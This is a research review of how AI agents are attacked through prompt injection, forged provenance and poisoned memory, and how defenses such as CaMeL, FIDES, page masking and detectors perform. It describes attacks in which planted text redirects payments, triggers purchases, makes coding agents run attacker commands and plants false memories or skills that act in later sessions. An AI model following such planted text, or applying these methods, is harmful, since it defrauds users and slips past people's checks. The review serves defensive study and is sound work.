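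Removal was the most effective of the defenses that left agents able to do at least 90% of their ordinary tasks. Attacks against it succeeded 6.6% of the time overall. It was much better at catching false goals, which read like orders, than false facts. In runs with GLM-5 and Sonnet 4.5, it completely deleted 78% to 85% of attacks on the goal but only 26% to 34% of those that misstated a fact or the meaning of a value. The gap remained after Zhang and colleagues rewrote the attacks to be harder to detect.

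The tool policy failed for a different reason. It can stop an agent from using a tool that the task doesn't require. But an agent settling a complaint needs to issue a refund, and the attack changes only the amount. Overall, 15.4% of attacks succeeded with the policy, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 95.3% to 74.9%. CaMeL, a defense that tracks where each value came from, let 1.3% of attacks succeed, but its agents completed 13.3% of ordinary tasks.

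These rates could be too high for real use, because every attack sits where the agent will read it and bears directly on its decision, which a real attacker can't ensure. They could also be too low, because every request tells the agent which record to rely on. A user who just asks an agent to pay the supplier's invoice gives no such guidance, so the agent has less reason to doubt a false total.

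False claims don't always work, even without a defense. Breitinger and colleagues cite an experiment in which planted comments claiming that code had already passed an audit didn't significantly change the verdicts of eight models reviewing it. But those models could check the code themselves, whereas an agent can't check a new account number without looking up the supplier's earlier records. Zhang and colleagues suggest checking each important value before the agent acts and accepting it only from a source with the authority to set it. For the invoice, that would mean taking the account number from the company's own supplier records, even if the invoice lists a different one.

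## Can software outside the model track where text came from?

An agent needs a reliable record of where each account number came from if it is to accept one only from a source with the authority to set it. Because hostile text can mislead the model, several research groups have used ordinary software outside the model to keep that record. The software labels each piece of data with its source, keeps the label attached as the agent uses the data, and blocks actions that untrusted data shouldn't influence, even when an attack has fooled the model into requesting them. Computer scientists developed this method, called information-flow control, for conventional programs in the 1970s.

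### How CaMeL works

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced CaMeL in 2025. It builds on a 2023 proposal by Willison to use one model for planning and another for reading untrusted text. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, an extension of CaMeL, describe how the original works:

1. The planning model sees the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. The program contains every tool call the task may need.
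2. An interpreter runs the program, makes the tool calls and stores each result in a variable. The planning model never sees what the variables contain.
3. When a step requires understanding a text, the program passes the variable to a second model, called the quarantined model. This model can return a value such as a name or a summary, but it has no tools.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and with the people who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their labels.
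5. Before each tool call, a rule for that tool examines the arguments and their labels, then allows or denies the call. The interpreter can also ask the user to confirm the action, as TechSpot reported.

### The invoice in CaMeL

Suppose the user asks for a summary of the supplier's latest invoice, which is in the mailbox. The planning model might write this program:

```
invoice = find_latest_email(sender="supplier")
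summary = ask_quarantined_model("Summarize this invoice", invoice)
show_user(summary)
```

The hostile line enters the variable `invoice` in the first step, and the quarantined model reads it in the second. Even if that model obeys the attacker, it can't send files, because it has no tool for sending them and the program contains no step that does so. The attacker can only corrupt the summary. Tallam and Miller (2025) point out in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that this can still do harm, because the summary might repeat the hostile instruction to a user who then follows it.

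If the user also asks the agent to pay the invoice, the program will take the amount and the account number from the invoice and pass them to a payment tool. The attacker can't add a second payment, but can change the account number in the first. Stopping that payment requires the labels. The account number is labeled as coming from an outside email, so a rule that allows payments only to accounts from trusted sources will block it. The same rule will block payment of a legitimate invoice, unless the program takes the number from the company's supplier records or the user confirms it.

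*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a mathematical model of such systems, includes a similar case in which an agent sends a message to an address that the quarantined model found in an untrusted email. The address keeps its untrusted label, while the subject and body come from trusted sources. If the email tool accepts only trusted subjects and bodies, the paper's theorem guarantees that injected text can't change them.

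### CaMeL's guarantee and its cost

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls CaMeL's main guarantee control-flow integrity. The agent can make only the sequences of tool calls that its plan allows, and the plan depends only on trusted information. Untrusted data can select a branch already in the plan, such as sending a reminder if an invoice is overdue, but it can't add a new one. This holds however the attack is worded, which training a model or marking its input doesn't guarantee.

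Agents built this way complete fewer tasks. The planning model has to write code for tool results it hasn't seen, so developers must document the exact format of every result. The model also can't choose new steps after reading a document, which a request like "do what this email asks" requires.

Tallam and Miller cite the original CaMeL work as completing 67% of AgentDojo tasks, but later tests found lower rates. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded and that it completed 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. Choi and colleagues measured a completion rate of 36.5% for CaMeL's strictest setting with GPT-5.2, compared with 86.5% without a defense. These tests used different setups, so they don't show a trend. CaMeL seems to lower completion rates less for stronger models. On professional tasks divided among several agents, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that it lowered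 the rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

### FIDES

Microsoft's FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) describe in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, lets the agent choose one action at a time instead of writing the whole plan first. Each piece of data has a trust label and a list of permitted readers. Anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data is untrusted, and only people who may read all the sources may read the result:

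readers(*x* and *y* combined) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*).

For example, if the user and the supplier may read an invoice, and the user and a manager may read a budget, only the user may read a report based on both.

When a tool returns something less trusted than the conversation so far, FIDES hides the untrusted parts in variables and leaves the rest visible. The agent can pass a variable to another tool without opening it or have a quarantined model process its contents. It can also open the variable, but the whole conversation then becomes untrusted. For a consequential action, such as a payment, the basic rule is

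allow the call only if ℓ(call) ⊔ ℓ(*a*₁) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(*a*ₙ) = trusted.

Here ℓ(call) is the trust label of the conversation in which the model chose the call, and the *a*'s are the call's arguments. The operator ⊔ combines labels, and the result is untrusted if any of them is untrusted. Developers can relax the rule for particular arguments, for example by allowing an untrusted message body but not an untrusted recipient.

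FIDES can also restrict the quarantined model to answering yes or no, and a developer may let the agent act on that answer because it is too short to contain an instruction. Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026), in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, object that a single bit can steer an agent onto a harmful branch of its plan. If the user says to pay the invoice once the goods have arrived, a false "yes" triggers the payment. The attacker can still choose only among outcomes that the plan allows, so the danger depends on the worst of them.

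Costa and colleagues prove that FIDES can block forbidden direct flows of data, but an observer might still learn something from which tools the agent calls. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, not counting cases the benchmark had misjudged. With the rules on, none succeeded against FIDES or an ordinary agent with labels. Hiding untrusted text is not enough, because FIDES without the rules let 21 attacks through.

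The rules reduce the share of ordinary tasks completed, and FIDES recovers some of that loss in every suite except travel:

| AgentDojo suite | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent with labels and rules | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Some of the lost tasks are ones FIDES is supposed to block. Many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, but FIDES blocks payments once the agent has read an untrusted file. A user who wants the agent to act on a file's instructions would need some way to label the file as trusted. Other tasks failed because GPT-4o mishandled variables. FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks with o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, compared with 41% with GPT-4o.

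### Masking parts of a web page

A mailbox tool returns the sender, date and body as separate fields, which software can label. A web page is harder to label because the buttons an agent needs are mixed with reviews and comments from strangers. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to separate them using the page's underlying structure. The site's owner marks the regions that contain outside material, and software replaces each region with a placeholder, such as "user comment", before the agent sees the page. To get information from a comment, the agent queries a quarantined model, which can return only a yes or no, a number, a date or a choice from a list.

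The agent never sees text from the masked regions, so it can't follow instructions planted there. None of the attacks in the researchers' tests succeeded. On ten purpose-built websites with 100 tasks, masking preserved the completion rates of three models and multiplied the typical cost per task by 1.05 to 1.84. On GitLab, a site for managing code, agents could no longer complete some tasks that required free text, such as finding out which feature somebody had requested. They could complete these again when the quarantined model was allowed to return text that the user had approved. Seip and colleagues warn that people who get many approval requests start approving them without looking.

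The guarantee requires an honest site owner and correct labels. For GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit, the researchers needed only 15 to 30 labeling rules per site. When the owner provides no labels, a model can infer them from a copy of the page with the text removed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed none of the untrusted groups of page elements on Reddit, about 7% on Booking.com and just over 10% on GitLab. Seip and colleagues tested this kind of labeling with a different model, Qwen3.8-27B, and it missed 44.1% of untrusted free text. Their own system missed none. It first hides the whole screen, then reveals only what it can identify as trusted, so a gap in its rules usually hides a harmless button instead of exposing the agent to an attack.

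An attacker can still corrupt the answers that the quarantined model gives about masked text. Seip and colleagues address this with a component that never sees the untrusted value. It works out from trusted sources what the value should be, and ordinary code compares the two. An attacker who changes the account number in an invoice can make the comparison fail, but can't get a different number accepted. With Qwen3.8-27B, this system completed 86.2% of one set of computer tasks with no successful attacks, while a version of CaMeL adapted to computer use completed 18.5%.

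### When the attack is in the request

Now suppose the user pastes the invoice into the request. In CaMeL, the planning model reads the hostile line before it writes the program. If it mistakes the line for part of the task, the program will include steps that collect the user's files and send them to the attacker, and the interpreter will treat those steps as part of a trusted plan.

The labels can even help the attacker. In the scheme that Nikolaou and colleagues use, a constant written into the plan counts as trusted. The planning model would copy the attacker's address into the program as a constant, which would make it more trusted than a genuine address that the agent found in an email. Whether the attack succeeds then depends on how well the planning model resists it, just as it would without CaMeL.

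CaMeL's rules can still block some harmful actions when the plan is corrupt. A rule that private files may go only to their permitted readers would stop this theft wherever the address came from. It wouldn't stop a payment to the attacker's account, because the software can't distinguish a pasted account number from one the user typed.

The researchers state this assumption openly. According to Nikolaou and colleagues, CaMeL's threat model counts the user's prompt, the system prompt and the output of some tools as trusted. Tallam and Miller object that phishing can lead an employee to submit a prompt that an attacker wrote. Costa and colleagues also assume that user messages are trusted, though developers using FIDES can label them untrusted. Nikolić and colleagues assume that the attacker controls only untrusted page content, and their software masks pages but not the user's request. AgentDojo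 plants its attacks in tool results, so the zero success rates above don't apply to an attack in an invoice that the user pastes into the prompt.

CaMeL and FIDES also treat tool descriptions as trusted. A deceptive description therefore reaches the planning model directly, and some models that resist injected instructions in tool results follow them in tool descriptions.

Peters-Gill and colleagues showed the same failure in a system of several agents. The user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. One agent retrieved the records, which contained a planted instruction. A second agent included a summary of the records in its request to a third agent, whose job was to send messages. The third agent's planning model read the instruction as part of the request and added a step that emailed the data to an outsider. All three agents used CaMeL, and each followed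 its own plan.

In a larger test with 949 attacks on each of five models, attacks succeeded an average of 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% when every agent used it. Every attack that still succeeded had passed from one agent's data into another agent's request. The 0.2% is a poor estimate for pasted invoices, because pasted text always reaches the planning model, while planted text in this test reached one only if an agent copied it into a request.

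### Keeping pasted text out of the plan

Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed the problem by splitting each request between agents into a message and a set of variables. The receiving agent's planning model reads the message but not the contents of the variables. The interpreter rejects any message that depends on a tool result and preserves the labels on the variables. After this change, no attack succeeded in the same test. The change lowered the completion rate on the professional tasks by a further 3.2 points on average.

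An application could treat its user's input the same way, sending the typed request to the planning model and storing the pasted invoice in a variable labeled as untrusted. The program would look almost the same as the one for the mailbox, and the same guarantee would apply. This works only if the software can distinguish pasted text from typed text, which is also the difficulty with marking text for the model. *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (2026) describes labels for everything the model can see, including the clipboard. Derived text inherits the labels of all its sources, so an attacker's words keep their label even after the model rewrites them.

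Tallam and Miller propose labeling files that users upload. Rules could then prevent the files' contents from influencing irreversible actions, such as sending external emails, without special permission. They also suggest screening the user's request for suspicious phrases and links. Screening might catch some pasted attacks, but it can't restore a guarantee because an attacker can reword the text. They don't test either proposal against attacks.

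FIDES allows a simpler but more restrictive solution, which is to label the whole request as untrusted. The agent could still summarize the pasted invoice, because FIDES doesn't count a reply to the user as a consequential action. It couldn't pay the invoice, even if the user had asked it to.

### Forged provenance

The forged emails and tool records that Choi and colleagues tested work because an ordinary agent has no separate record of sources. They call this kind of attack agent data injection, and they divide an agent's data into a trusted part *D*ₜ, such as the sender address supplied by the mail service, and an untrusted part *D*ᵤ, such as the body of the email. The attacker adds text *A* to the untrusted part, and the model *M* responds almost as if it were in the trusted part:

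*M*(*I*, *D*ₜ, *D*ᵤ + *A*) ≈ *M*(*I*, *D*ₜ + *A*, *D*ᵤ),

where *I* stands for the instructions. In an ordinary injection, the model would treat *A* as part of *I*. Here the agent keeps working on the user's task, but with false information about where things came from.

In one demonstration, a product review imitated an entry in the list of buttons that a browser agent reads. When the agent tried to open more reviews, it clicked "Buy Now" instead. The attack worked on Claude in Chrome, Antigravity and Nanobrowser, but not on ChatGPT Atlas, which gives page elements unpredictable identifiers. In another demonstration, a public comment appeared to come from a software project's maintainer, and three coding agents ran the attacker's command when users asked them to apply the maintainer's fix.

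Choi and colleagues then tested 108 forgeries on AgentDojo with GPT-5.2:

| Defense | What it does | Forgeries that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.1% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | Scans incoming text for injections | 50.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | Checks that actions fit the user's request | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT | Makes a plan before reading outside data | 40.7% |
| CaMeL without rules | Separates planning from reading | 25.0% |
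| CaMeL, normal setting | Also tracks labels and applies rules | 23.1% |
| Progent | Checks tool calls against rules for the task | 22.2% |
| CaMeL, strict setting | Also tracks indirect influence | 0% |

Prompt Guard detected none of the forgeries, although it caught about a third of ordinary injections. AlignmentCheck allowed most forgeries because the agent's actions fit the request. CaMeL without rules protected the plan, but forged details led the quarantined model to extract the wrong values. Progent let agents complete 81.4% of ordinary tasks, more than twice as many as strict CaMeL did.

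CaMeL's normal setting did little better than having no rules because of a programming error. When the quarantined model extracted a value from a tool result, the software dropped the value's untrusted label, so the value could pass the checks. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) explains that labels can be lost even without such errors, because models paraphrase and combine their inputs. Software can avoid this by treating everything derived from untrusted data as untrusted, but that could block much of the agent's useful work.

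## What changes when planted text is saved in the agent's memory?

If text loses its label during a task and the agent saves that text to memory, the loss can affect every later task as well as the current one. A language model keeps nothing between conversations, so the software around it stores notes, summaries and past plans, and puts them back into the input when they seem useful.

### How text gets in and out

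Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, describe four ways that text gets into an agent's long-term memory:

- Text in the input tells the agent to remember something, and the agent stores it as given.
- The operator's standing instructions tell the agent to save anything useful, and the model decides what qualifies.
- The conversation ends or grows too long, and the model condenses it into a summary.
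- The agent finishes a task and writes up its steps as a reusable procedure, called a skill.

Only the first way requires a command. For the other three, hostile text just has to look worth keeping.

Some products load every saved note into each new conversation, while others search for notes related to the current request. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested both methods in *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* Hostile text returned to the agent's input every time when it was in storage that the agent always loads, and about half the time when it was in storage that the agent has to search.

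### Where the label disappears

Suppose a user asks an agent to look up a supplier's delivery times, and the supplier's web page also falsely states that customers send copies of their invoices to an outside address.

1. The agent opens the page, and the statement enters the input under the tool label.
2. The conversation grows long, so the model summarizes it. The summary mentions the delivery times and adds that copies of invoices go to the outside address. The model wrote this text, and nothing in it shows that the claim came from the page.
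3. The memory system extracts facts from the summary and stores a note that the user sends copies of invoices to that address. The note has no field for its source.
4. A month later, the user asks the agent to file an invoice. The software finds the note and adds it to the input under the system or user label.

The tool label disappears at step 2. Step 3 makes the loss permanent because the stored note contains nothing software could use to restore the label. At step 4, the statement gets a more trusted label than it had on the page. It looks like the user's preference, or like the agent's own knowledge if the note describes the supplier instead of the user.

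Dash and colleagues found no robust mechanism in current systems for tracking where stored entries came from. HERMES, one of the two agents they tested, copies its memory into the system prompt at the start of each session, which puts saved web text beside the operator's instructions.

### Early demonstrations

AgentPoison, a 2024 attack, placed malicious records directly in an agent's memory or knowledge base, so the attacker needed access to the storage. In May 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that untrusted content could make ChatGPT use its own memory tool to add false memories or delete real ones.

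MINJA, a 2025 attack, planted memories through ordinary queries. Its developers reported that more than 95% of attempts put the text into memory and that more than 70% of attacks succeeded on most datasets. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) notes that they tested it largely in idealized settings. *MemPoison* (2026) points out that many real memory systems discard text that seems unimportant and split unrelated statements into separate entries, so crude attacks often fail at the saving stage.

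### Corrupted plans and false memories

Two studies from 2025 compared memory attacks with ordinary prompt injection. Both let the attacker edit memory, so they measured the effects of hostile text already in memory but not how often attackers manage to put it there.

Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues (2025), in *Context manipulation attacks*, tested two web agents, Agent-E and Browser-use, on 45 browsing tasks. The attacker wanted the agent to enter the user's name, address and date of birth on an outside website. The attacker placed hostile text either in a web page or in the agent's own records (the stored plan for Agent-E and the history of past steps for Browser-use). Without defenses, both kinds of attack succeeded more than 80% of the time.

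The researchers put delimiters around web content and added safety guidelines to the system prompt. Attacks through web pages then succeeded far less often, but attacks through the agent's records still succeeded 46% of the time on Agent-E and 63% on Browser-use. The delimiters surrounded only outside content, so nothing marked the corrupted plan as suspicious.

Those rates are for text that led from the user's task to the attacker's goal in plausible steps. For a recipe search, the false plan added a step to find nearby restaurants that serve the dish, which gave the agent a reason to look up the user's address. Steps unrelated to the task never worked on Agent-E and worked 19% of the time on Browser-use.

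In *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025) compared attacks that put the same core instruction in either a tool result or memory, using simulated cryptocurrency tasks. All three system prompts they tried used delimiters to mark retrieved text as data. The table shows attack success rates for two of the four models on trading tasks.

| Model | System prompt | Attack in a tool result | Attack in memory |
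|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Default | 0.8% | 73.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Security warnings | 0.3% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Ask before transactions | 0.2% | 35.9% |
| GPT-4o | Default | 75.1% | 96.2% |
| GPT-4o | Security warnings | 21.9% | 74.3% |
| GPT-4o | Ask before transactions | 4.1% | 43.9% |

The memory attack succeeded more often than the attack through tool results in 35 of 36 comparisons across models, tasks and prompts. On Sonnet 3.7, the security warnings stopped nearly all of the remaining attacks through tool results, but more than half of the memory attacks still worked. The prompt that told agents to ask first reduced both success rates, partly because agents did less overall. GPT-4o completed 68 of 78 trading tasks with the default prompt and 11 with this one.

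Storage in memory is only one of the differences between the last two columns. The test software delivered memories in a message with the user label, while text in tool results kept the tool label. Syed and Yasaei found that many models obey text more often under the user label even when no memory is involved. The wording around the instruction also differed. A neutral phrase introduced the memories, but in tool results the instruction came inside a conspicuous "important message" addressed to the model, which newer models may have learned to reject. The gap therefore reflects the combined advantage an attacker gains from memory, a trusted label and unobtrusive wording, all three of which real systems often provide.

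Training worked better than warnings. Patlan, Sheng and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 2,200 blockchain requests with false memories and 3,000 harmless requests. The success rate of memory attacks fell from 85.1% to 1.7%, and the model could still do its ordinary tasks. But the test used simple one-step tasks and the same general kind of attack as the training.

### The same text, now and later

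In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) let the agent save text to memory itself. They added one hostile text to a tool result in the first session, then gave the agent a series of ordinary tasks, each in a new session. They tested the agent, which ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, with five memory systems.

| Memory system | Later tasks in which the text came back | Attack succeeded in the first task | Attack succeeded per later task | Runs with at least one later success |
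|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 89.8% | 25.3% | 21.0% | 45.7% |
| Memora | 86.2% | 23.1% | 20.4% | 38.7% |
| Letta | 64.9% | 24.2% | 15.3% | 16.7% |
| Mem0 | 56.7% | 21.0% | 7.9% | 14.5% |
| Graphiti | 33.4% | 23.1% | 7.8% | 24.7% |

The planted text was more effective in the first task than in any one later task. But the attacker gets another chance with every task, and with A-MEM and Memora, the share of runs in which the attack succeeded at least once in a later task was well above the share in which it succeeded immediately.

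The researchers then used another model to rewrite the text so that it would work through memory. With the rewritten text, the success rate per later task was higher than the immediate rate in all five systems. On Letta, the rate per later task rose from 15.3% to 46.3%, while the immediate rate hardly changed. A test that ends with the first task would have missed nearly all of this increase.

Planted text saved in memory usually becomes less effective over time. In runs of up to 60 sessions, attacks succeeded less often in later sessions on every system except Letta. When memory already contained about 48 harmless conversations, the success rate per task was at most 5.3%, and zero on Letta. Even then, attacks succeeded at least once in later sessions in 45% of the runs with Memora.

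### Why some memories have more influence

An attack through memory has one more step than an ordinary planted attack, because the agent has to save the text before it can meet it again:

P(success) = P(saved) × P(returns to the input | saved) × P(obeyed | returns).

Xie and colleagues tested five models in simulated shopping, travel and finance. On average, the agents saved the planted text 77.4% of the time. It returned from memory in 86.3% of those cases, and the agents acted on it in 64.6% of the cases where it returned. Overall, 41.9% of attacks succeeded, which differs slightly from the product of the three averages because the rates varied between models.

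False facts succeeded 73.6% of the time, attempts to change the agent's actions 35.5%, and false preferences only 6.8%. The agents often kept their existing criteria for choosing a product or a flight. In the web-agent study by Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues, by contrast, corrupted plans changed the agent's answers to questions of opinion 94.7% of the time and its answers to factual questions 18.7%. This is likely because the web agent could look up the facts but had nothing to check an opinion against.

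The agent's design can matter as much as its model. Dash and colleagues ran OpenClaw and HERMES on the same model, gpt-oss-120b. OpenClaw saved the hostile text in 34% of cases and later acted on 17% of what it had saved. HERMES, which saves more freely and loads its memory automatically, saved the text in 67% of cases and acted on 65% of what it had saved. Multiplying the two rates for each agent gives a rough overall attack success rate of 6% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES.

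### Attacks that arrive with the request and act later

The distinction between delivery paths is less clear when an agent has memory, because an attack can arrive with one request and remain in storage until the next. Xie and colleagues therefore classify attacks by route, direct or indirect, and separately by whether they take effect in the same session or a later one.

Microsoft found "Summarize with AI" links that also fill in an instruction to remember a company. This injection is direct because it arrives with the user's request, but its effect is delayed. The assistant provides the summary, so the user sees nothing wrong. The saved note may influence a recommendation weeks later, and by then the assistant treats it as the user's own preference. Every prompt Microsoft found contained wording meant to make the effect last, such as "in future conversations".

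In this case, the request is mislabeled from the beginning as the user's words, so a rule that only users may create memories would allow it. Microsoft also warns that an assistant that trusts a site may extend that trust to comments strangers post there. A company that only wanted publicity could then make its customers easier targets for someone else's planted attack.

Text that one user sends in a request can also be saved in the agent's memory and later affect another user. Patlan, Sheng and colleagues demonstrated this on ElizaOS, software for agents that trade cryptocurrency. They sent an agent a Discord message that contained a fake conversation history and ended with a harmless question about flowers. The agent answered the question and stored the whole message. When a user on X later asked for a transfer, the agent sent the money to the attacker's address, because it used the same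 memory on both platforms. The transfer took place on a test network.

Attached documents are another mixed case. Pulipaka and colleagues found that once a false memory from such a document was in the store, a search returned it for 94% to 98% of related agent tasks but only 13% to 18% of unrelated ones. When the search for a related task returned the memory, agents did what the attacker wanted 60% to 89% of the time. From document to action, the whole attack succeeded on 3% to 66% of related tasks, depending on the model.

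*MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the two routes in OpenClaw and Claude Code. In direct attacks, the request itself contained a rule attributed to a collaborator with little authority. In indirect attacks, the rule was in outside content. Once an agent had saved a rule, it followed direct rules in a later session 75% to 90% of the time, compared with 59% to 76% for indirect rules. The direct rate was 13 to 19 percentage points higher in each of the four combinations of agent and model. However, the two groups contained different attacks, so the route may not be the cause of the difference. In the first session, the agent was also asked to adopt a working convention, which made it natural to save the rule.

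### Stored text that the agent should obey

Agents are meant to follow some stored text. Coding agents commonly load a project file at the start of each session, with instructions for things like running tests or naming variables. Skills contain instructions for carrying out a kind of task. The agent can't ignore the instructions in these files, because the user or operator has given them authority for that purpose.

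Instruction files that load automatically are attractive targets because the attacker doesn't need to guess what the user will ask next. The always-loaded storage that Xie and colleagues tested gives attackers the same advantage. An instruction file may also affect everyone who works on the project.

Planted rules about a project's code, data or settings were among the most successful in *MemHarmBench*. An agent that had saved one of these rules from outside content followed it 85% of the time on average. In 83% of cases, it also delivered a complete plan with no visible malfunction. Some of these plans included validation and approval steps alongside the unauthorized setting, which would make them look careful to a reviewer.

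Stating where a rule applies provides some protection. Wang, Feng and colleagues changed only the field that specified which records a hostile rule covered. When the field didn't match the record in the task, Claude Code followed the rule 20 percentage points less often with GPT-5 and 15 points less often with Gemini 2.5 Flash. But when it had saved the mismatched rule, Claude Code still followed it more than 60% of the time.

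Skills that agents write for themselves can also carry harmful steps into later sessions. Dash and colleagues gave HERMES tasks designed to get a harmful step into the procedure it wrote up afterward. The step ended up in a saved skill 58.3% of the time, and 61.7% of those skills influenced a later session, for an overall rate of about 36%. HERMES saves new skills without checking them. When it revises a skill after use, it treats any step that ran without an error as confirmed, so a harmful step that runs successfully becomes more established.

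Since the agent has to obey these files, protection has to come from controlling who can change them. Software could load only the version the user approved and ask for approval again after any change, including the agent's own. The user could still miss one bad line in a long file, so consequential actions would still need limits.

### Labels saved with memories

Dash and colleagues propose recording the source of each memory when the agent saves it, so that software can give less weight to memories from untrusted sources or quarantine them. In the invoice example, the agent would save the note with a record that it came from the supplier's web page, and later retrieve it as outside information. They did not test this proposal.

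Telling the model where a memory came from is unlikely to be enough. In the cryptocurrency tests, a warning that the text was data, not instructions, preceded every memory, but most memory attacks on Sonnet 3.7 still succeeded with the default prompt. Software could enforce restrictions based on a source label, as CaMeL and FIDES do, but the label would have to carry over into every summary of the text. If the text came from a prefilled link, the application would have to record the link as the source, not the user who clicked it.

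### Review before saving

A filter could check each memory before the agent saves it, but current filters work best on attacks that contain obvious commands. PromptArmor, the most accurate of four detectors that Dash and colleagues tested, caught 84% of attacks with telltale signs such as explicit commands and 43% of those that resembled ordinary facts or records. Retraining the detectors or adapting them to memory attacks helped little. Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) also found, in a different paper called *MemPoison*, that defenses applied at saving are much weaker against attacks more complex than a single corrupted entry.

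Instructions to the model can prevent some false memories. Pulipaka and colleagues marked outside content and told assistants not to form memories from it. With this defense, GPT-5.5 saved 4.6% of false memories about the user's preferences and beliefs, down from 99.8%, and an adaptive attack raised the rate only to 4.8%. GPT-5.4 still saved 69.6% with the same defense, and 84.0% under the adaptive attack. A different set of instructions, refined automatically, reduced Kimi K2.6's rate to 6.2%, but an adaptive attack raised it to 64.6%.

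The user could also review each new memory before the agent saves it. People know their own preferences, so they can easily reject a note that wrongly claims they send copies of invoices to an outside address. They are less likely to spot a wrong account number. Many assistants already let users inspect their saved memories, and Microsoft advises people to delete any they don't recognize, but by then the agent may have used them.

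Saving less is a simpler precaution. OpenClaw's cautious rules about what to save partly explain why it did so much better than HERMES, but an agent that saves less is less useful on long projects.

### Expiry

An expiry date would limit how long a false memory could do harm. Waiting for the memory to fade is not enough. Wang, Feng and colleagues found that, among rules Claude Code had initially saved, the success rate after four unrelated sessions fell only from 70% to 60% with GPT-5, and from 62.5% to 50% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A short limit would also erase preferences the user wants the agent to keep, unless the limit applied only to memories from outside sources, which again requires a label.

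Expiry also has to cover copies. When an agent acts on a false memory, it may save a record of what it did, which also contains the false claim. With the rewritten attacks in *MemoryDojo*, between 37% and 63% of the cases in which hostile text came back involved such later entries, depending on the memory system. A copy with a new date would outlast the original, so it would have to inherit the original's expiry date as well as its source. Deletion has to cover copies too, because after a user deletes a suspicious memory, the claim can return from a copy the user never saw.

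## Does a defense that stops one kind of attack stop the other?

An attacker who fails to get text into an agent's memory can still try a tool result, a tool description or a file that the user attaches. Few researchers have tested the same defense on two of these paths. Those who did usually found that how well the defense worked on one path did not reliably predict how well it worked on the other.

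### Three defenses, two places in a tool

In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib and colleagues repeated their comparison of tool results and tool descriptions under three of AgentDojo's built-in defenses, using three models and the banking suite.

| Defense | Attacks in tool results that succeeded | Attacks in tool descriptions that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
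|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1% | 51.1% | 64.6% |
| Repeating the user's request | 10.4% | 54.6% | 72.9% |
| Delimiters | 17.4% | 53.9% | 68.8% |
| Tool filter | 0.0% | 0.0% | 27.1% |

Repeating the request helped against attacks in tool results but not against attacks in tool descriptions. This is unsurprising, because repetition and delimiters both act on text that arrives while the agent is working, and neither changes the tool descriptions. According to the paper's introduction, both defenses substantially reduce attacks through tool results, but its figures support this only for repetition. Delimiters lowered the rate by less than one percentage point.

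The tool filter hides the descriptions of tools that the task doesn't seem to need. Hiding the attacker's extra tool removes its description and prevents the agent from calling it, so the two zeros probably mean that the hostile text never reached the agent. The filter would do less against a hostile line in an email, because an agent needs the mailbox tool to summarize an invoice. The filter also hid tools that the agents needed, and the agents completed fewer than half as many tasks as before.

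### Detectors for prompts and for documents

A detector is a separate program, usually a small language model, that scores how likely a text is to contain an attack. The application blocks any text that scores above a threshold. Some developers train their detectors mainly on chat messages, including jailbreaks, and others use documents or tool results containing injections.

With Microsoft's Prompt Shields, a commercial detector, the application submits the user's prompt and any documents in separate fields, and the service returns a verdict on each. It checks the prompt for attempts by the user to get around the rules, and the documents for instructions hidden by an outsider. An email or an attached invoice belongs in the documents field, but an invoice that the user pastes into the request would normally end up in the prompt field, where the check is for a misbehaving user.

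Some evidence suggests that prompts and documents need separate checks. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested three small detectors and a general language model prompted to act as one. He set each detector's threshold to wrongly flag 1% of harmless chat prompts, and kept that threshold for all other text. The table shows the share of attacks each detector missed.

| Detector | Jailbreaks sent alone | Injections sent alone | Scams and misinformation in a document | Changes to the task in a document |
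|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 13.6% | 54.8% | 65.0% | 69.3% |
| Prompt Guard 2, large | 1.0% | 53.2% | 21.7% | 69.3% |
| Prompt Guard 2, small | 8.3% | 83.7% | 90.0% | 96.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B as a judge | 8.1% | 31.2% | 46.7% | 80.5% |

All four detectors caught most jailbreaks but missed most of the document attacks in the last column, where the planted instructions were for tasks such as translating or encoding the answer. The delivery path can't fully explain this, because the three small detectors also missed more than half of the injections sent alone, and the larger Prompt Guard did better on scams inside documents than on injections sent alone.

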